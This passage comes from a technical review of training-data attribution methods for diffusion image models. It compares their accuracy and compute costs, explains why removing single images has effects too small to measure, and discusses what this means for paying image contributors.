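The next table shows the average AUC that Liu and colleagues measured for each method. It gives the one-off time on an H100 and the size of the stored data as ranges over the three datasets.

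| Method | AUC, CIFAR-10 | AUC, ArtBench | AUC, MS-COCO | One-off time | Cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 | 0.03–0.08 h | 0.10–0.24 GB |
| DINO similarity | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 | 0.005–0.01 h | 0.15–0.36 GB |
| D-TRAK | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 | not reported | not reported |
| DAS | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 | 12.3–38.1 h | 3.3–7.8 GB |
| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 | none | none |
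| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 | 1.7–6.4 h | 2.4–2.5 GB |
| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 | 3.8–10.0 h | 0.15–0.36 GB |

The table leaves out the pass over the training set that MUCS makes for every query and TID makes for every batch of queries. CLIP, DINO, DAS and TIDE each take less than a second per query.

On MS-COCO, DINO and DAS differ by 0.002, far less than the standard errors of about 0.025. Yet DINO took 37 seconds to prepare the training set, while DAS took 38.1 hours. Similarity search does much worse on the other two datasets. On ArtBench, DINO is only a little better than random deletion, while DAS reaches 0.804. MS-COCO is the only one of the three with captions, so it is the closest to a text-to-image system, but it also has the smallest differences between methods, with DINO, DAS, MUCS and TIDE all scoring between 0.73 and 0.75.

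### The winner depends on the measure

In the first table, AbU+ causes the largest rise in loss and D-TRAK the largest pixel difference. D-TRAK's lead in pixel difference is within the standard error with 4,000 deletions, but it also leads with 500 and 1,000. When Wang and colleagues use CLIP to compare the original and regenerated pictures, AbU+ leads again.

Similarly, the averages in the second table don't show that the best method depends on the similarity measure. On MS-COCO, TID has the highest AUC by three of the four measures. The fourth uses CLIP to compare the pictures' content, and there DINO leads with 0.811, followed by the CLIP search with 0.799 and TID with 0.788. Deleting photographs of similar things probably changes what a picture shows more than its layout or texture. The appropriate measure would therefore depend on whether a dispute is over a copied character or a copied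 composition.

The AUC also doesn't measure how large the changes are. On ArtBench, MUCS and TIDE both score 0.850, but MUCS's deletions lowered the average similarity to the original pictures by 16.4 per cent and TIDE's by 13.7 per cent. Random deletion lowered it by 2 to 3 per cent.

The two studies disagree about D-TRAK and DINO even on the same photographs. D-TRAK is clearly ahead in Wang and colleagues' test, while DINO is slightly ahead in Liu and colleagues' test. The studies used different diffusion models, and Liu and colleagues had to adapt D-TRAK to a variant of diffusion it was not designed for. The studies also seem to have used different encoders, since the paper that Liu and colleagues cite for DINO describes the newer DINOv2. In Wang and colleagues' test, DINOv2 did worse than the original DINO, and with 4,000 deletions it raised the loss by 6.26, less than TRAK did.

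Each table comes from a team presenting its own new method, which leads in most columns. Neither table includes TracIn or an ordinary influence function with EK-FAC, although the latter had the best LDS in the tests by Mlodozeniec and colleagues. The closest substitute is AbU+, whose score approximates an influence function with EK-FAC. Its good results suggest that the influence-function formula works when the curvature estimate is good enough, but they do not replace a direct comparison.

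### Why no one has retrained Stable Diffusion

Wang and colleagues tested their Stable Diffusion index only on how well it predicts AbU+'s rankings, because repeated retraining would have taken too much computation. None of the other studies discussed here retrained the base model. Zheng and colleagues and Brokman and colleagues calculated LDS values for versions of Stable Diffusion, but they repeated only the fine-tuning, which uses a small number of added images.

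The main training stage of i1, a current model, took 383 hours. On the same machine, leave-K-out retraining for one method, one value of K and 110 queries would take nearly five years. An LDS benchmark with 500 models, each trained for half as long, would take about 11 years, but it could be reused for every method.

Measuring seed consistency takes much less computation. The developer already has the original model, so testing one method on 20 queries needs only two more training runs, one without the examples the method lists and one without randomly listed examples. For i1's main stage, that would take 32 days. This is a lot for an academic group, but a company that regularly trains such models could do it. One pair of runs and 20 queries would give an imprecise result, but it would be the first direct evidence at this scale.

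### When removing an image changes nothing measurable

The effect that retraining tests try to measure shrinks as the training set grows, so more computing power would not solve every problem. Mlodozeniec and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kadkhodaie and colleagues, who trained diffusion models on non-overlapping sets of images. Once the sets were large enough, the models generated nearly identical pictures from the same noise.

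Mlodozeniec and colleagues found nearly constant log-probabilities, which fits this result. When they trained models on separate parts of CIFAR-10, the models gave generated images different likelihoods only if the training sets were small. Above a certain size, it was extremely rare for two models to rank a pair of images in opposite orders. The training loss and the ELBO showed the same pattern, although the ELBO became stable with fewer training images.

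If replacing all the training images makes almost no difference, removing one is unlikely to make a bigger one, unless that image is very unusual. The LDS can hide this problem because it uses only ranks, and retrained models can be ranked even when the differences between them are tiny. As these differences shrink, more of the ranking comes from the randomness of training. If an image's effect becomes ten times smaller and the randomness stays the same, detecting it takes a hundred times as many training runs.

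On MS-COCO, deleting AbU+'s top 500 photographs raised the loss by 2.3 thousandths more than random deletion did, an average of less than 0.005 thousandths per photograph. The standard error over 110 queries was 0.17 thousandths, about 37 times that average. If all 500 photographs mattered equally, showing that one of them had an effect would take about 590,000 retrained models. The most influential photograph presumably matters more than the average, but no test at this scale has measured its effect alone.

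Influence is also spread across many photographs. Removing the top 500 produced only about a third of the excess rise in loss that removing the top 4,000 did. A top-ten list therefore probably leaves out most of what the picture depends on.

Attribution is still meaningful, because it matters which images the model learned from. Liu and colleagues' targeted deletions changed pictures that random deletions of a similar size left almost intact. But the list for each query contained about 2,400 photographs, and the same share of LAION-400M would be 8 million images. The retraining evidence therefore supports claims only about large groups of images, not about any single image.

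### What this means for paying contributors

A scheme that paid contributors according to the effect of removing their images would pay most of them nothing for most generated pictures. If a photographer had 50 ordinary street scenes in a corpus of 400 million images, the model would almost certainly generate the same picture without them. The same is true of nearly every other contributor, although the model would be worthless if all their images were removed. The scheme would therefore distribute very little money, however accurate the attribution method.

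Shares of a fixed amount divided according to the ranking would be tiny and uncertain. If a platform divided the entire ten-cent price of a picture equally among the 4,000 highest-ranked images, each would earn 0.0025 cents. The rankings also aren't reliable enough to tell with any confidence whether a particular image belongs among the 4,000.

Payment by attribution is more plausible where a few contributors supply most of the training images for a particular subject or style. Such a contributor might be an artist with a distinctive style, the owner of a character, or an agency with the only large collection on a subject. The relevant images may be relatively few even in an enormous corpus, so removing them could have a visible effect. Payment by attribution is also more plausible when a model reproduces a training image almost exactly, though Wang and colleagues note that models typically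 generate pictures distinct from any single training image. For everyone else, a flat fee for inclusion in the training set would avoid paying for differences that nobody can measure.

### Choosing a method

For one disputed image and a corpus of around 100,000 images, AbU+ and MUCS are practical, taking one to two and a half GPU-hours per query on MS-COCO. For more than a few queries, TID is a better choice because the queries can share one pass over the training set. With a web-scale corpus, the practical option is to select 100,000 candidates by similarity and rank them with AbU+. On Stable Diffusion, this took Wang and colleagues about 15 hours per test query, or $30 at $2 per GPU-hour.

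Investigators with hundreds of queries and a large budget can use influence functions with EK-FAC and compute the training gradients in a single pass for all the queries. For LAION-400M, that pass costs at least $260,000. EK-FAC is a better choice here than TRAK or D-TRAK because it doesn't depend on tuned damping.

A platform that wants to attribute every picture needs a distilled index. Computing the rankings needed to train one for Stable Diffusion cost about $30,000. TIDE needs much less preparation and did well in the retraining tests, but only on models with about 100 million parameters.

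Someone with access to the images but not to the model can use DINO, but it finds similar images, and presenting them as sources would be misleading. A Shapley method that values each contributor's whole collection is better for dividing money among artists or dataset owners. This took an estimated five to seven days for the 258 artists in ArtBench. Plain TracIn with a few checkpoints from the middle of training is probably enough for finding outliers and wrong labels in the training data.

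Before relying on any of these rankings, a developer can train a small model on a sample of the same corpus and run the seed-consistency test on it. After the original model is trained, the test takes two more training runs for every 20 queries. It would at least show whether a method does no better than random deletion.
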